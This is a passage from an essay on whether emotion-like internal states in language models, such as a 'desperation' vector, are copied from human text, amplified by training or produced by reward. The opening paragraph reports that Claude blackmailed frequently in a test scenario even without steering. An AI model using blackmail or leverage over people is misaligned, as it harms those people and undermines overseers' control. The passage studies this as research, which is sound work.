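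If steering did nothing, a gap as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would still appear about 6% of the time with 100 trials in each condition. The model also blackmailed so often without steering that steering toward desperation could not have increased the rate much. The large effects on blackmail in Claude therefore still need a convincing replication.

### Copied, put to use or invented

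A model could have acquired a state like desperation in three ways. It could have just copied the state from human text. It could have copied the state, and later training could have strengthened it because it raised the reward. Or training could have produced the state without copying it, because it solved a problem, as might happen in an agent that had never read anything.

The evidence for copying is strong. According to Anthropic, Claude inherited its emotion vectors from pretraining, and post-training mainly changed when they become active, for instance making "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "exasperated" less. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes and found nearly the same arrangement of emotions in all six models. Part of this arrangement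 was already present in the table that converts tokens into numbers, before the model had processed any context, and it correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at about 0.5 there.

Post-training can also amplify a copied trait that seems to have no use. Soligo and colleagues, whom Hollowell cites, found that base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were similarly prone to express distress, and that instruction training made Gemma more so. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* describes Gemma 3 becoming more frustrated and distressed as users keep rejecting its answers.

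Whether models use their copied emotions is less certain. The steering experiments show that the vectors have effects, but something can have effects without serving a function, as a limp does. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust argues that Claude's emotion equivalents help it to solve problems. In her example, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it had used up much of its token budget, and Claude then decided to work more efficiently. The vector may have acted as an alarm that prompted the decision, but noticing the budget might have caused both. Researchers could test this by suppressing the vector and seeing whether Claude still decides to work more efficiently.

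The best evidence of use comes from an experiment on reward. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models to navigate mazes made of emoji. They rewarded the models for reaching a ruler and punished them for reaching a card index, and chose these objects because neither has much emotional meaning. They then extracted one vector for choices that led to reward and another for choices that led to punishment.

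After training, these vectors separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, although nothing in the maze was pleasant or unpleasant. Steering with them changed how positive and confident a model sounded and how often it backtracked or refused requests. The reward vector was also more active when a model answered maths questions correctly, even when comparing answers given with the same confidence. Swapping the roles of the emoji gave the same results, so the choice of emoji didn't cause them.

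The vectors had similar effects on models that had never been trained on the maze, including one that had only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have connected the reward to an existing representation of things going well or badly. This resembles the role Eldar and colleagues gave mood, although the experiment doesn't show that the model keeps a running average. It is evidence that training can use a copied representation, at least for a broad sense of good and bad. The evidence doesn't extend to desperation or guilt, and Han and colleagues leave open how much else reward affects.

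The Claude study can't show whether training would produce emotions from scratch, because Claude was trained on human writing about them. Agents trained without human data could show this, but the clearest examples have only the ingredients of an emotion. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, estimated its chance of winning and resigned when the estimate fell too low. Simon would have called this discouragement, which can end a task without any emotion. AlphaGo Zero's designers had also built in both the estimate and the rule for resigning, and training only made the estimate accurate. Similarly, the simulated agents that did better with a penalty for thirst got it from researchers who had searched through thousands of reward functions.

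A better test would start with networks that have random parameters, some memory and a world containing several unrelated dangers, such as predators, fires and floods. Researchers could look for a single internal state that any of these dangers triggers, that makes the agent stop foraging and move faster, and that outlasts the danger. They could then make the dangers predictable, or pause the world while the agent decides. If the state appeared only when dangers were sudden and the world kept moving, that would support Simon's account and give us a reason to expect something like fear in agents not trained on descriptions of it. If the agents survived just as well with a separate reflex for each danger, the general-purpose fear that people have would seem much less likely to develop independently in other agents.
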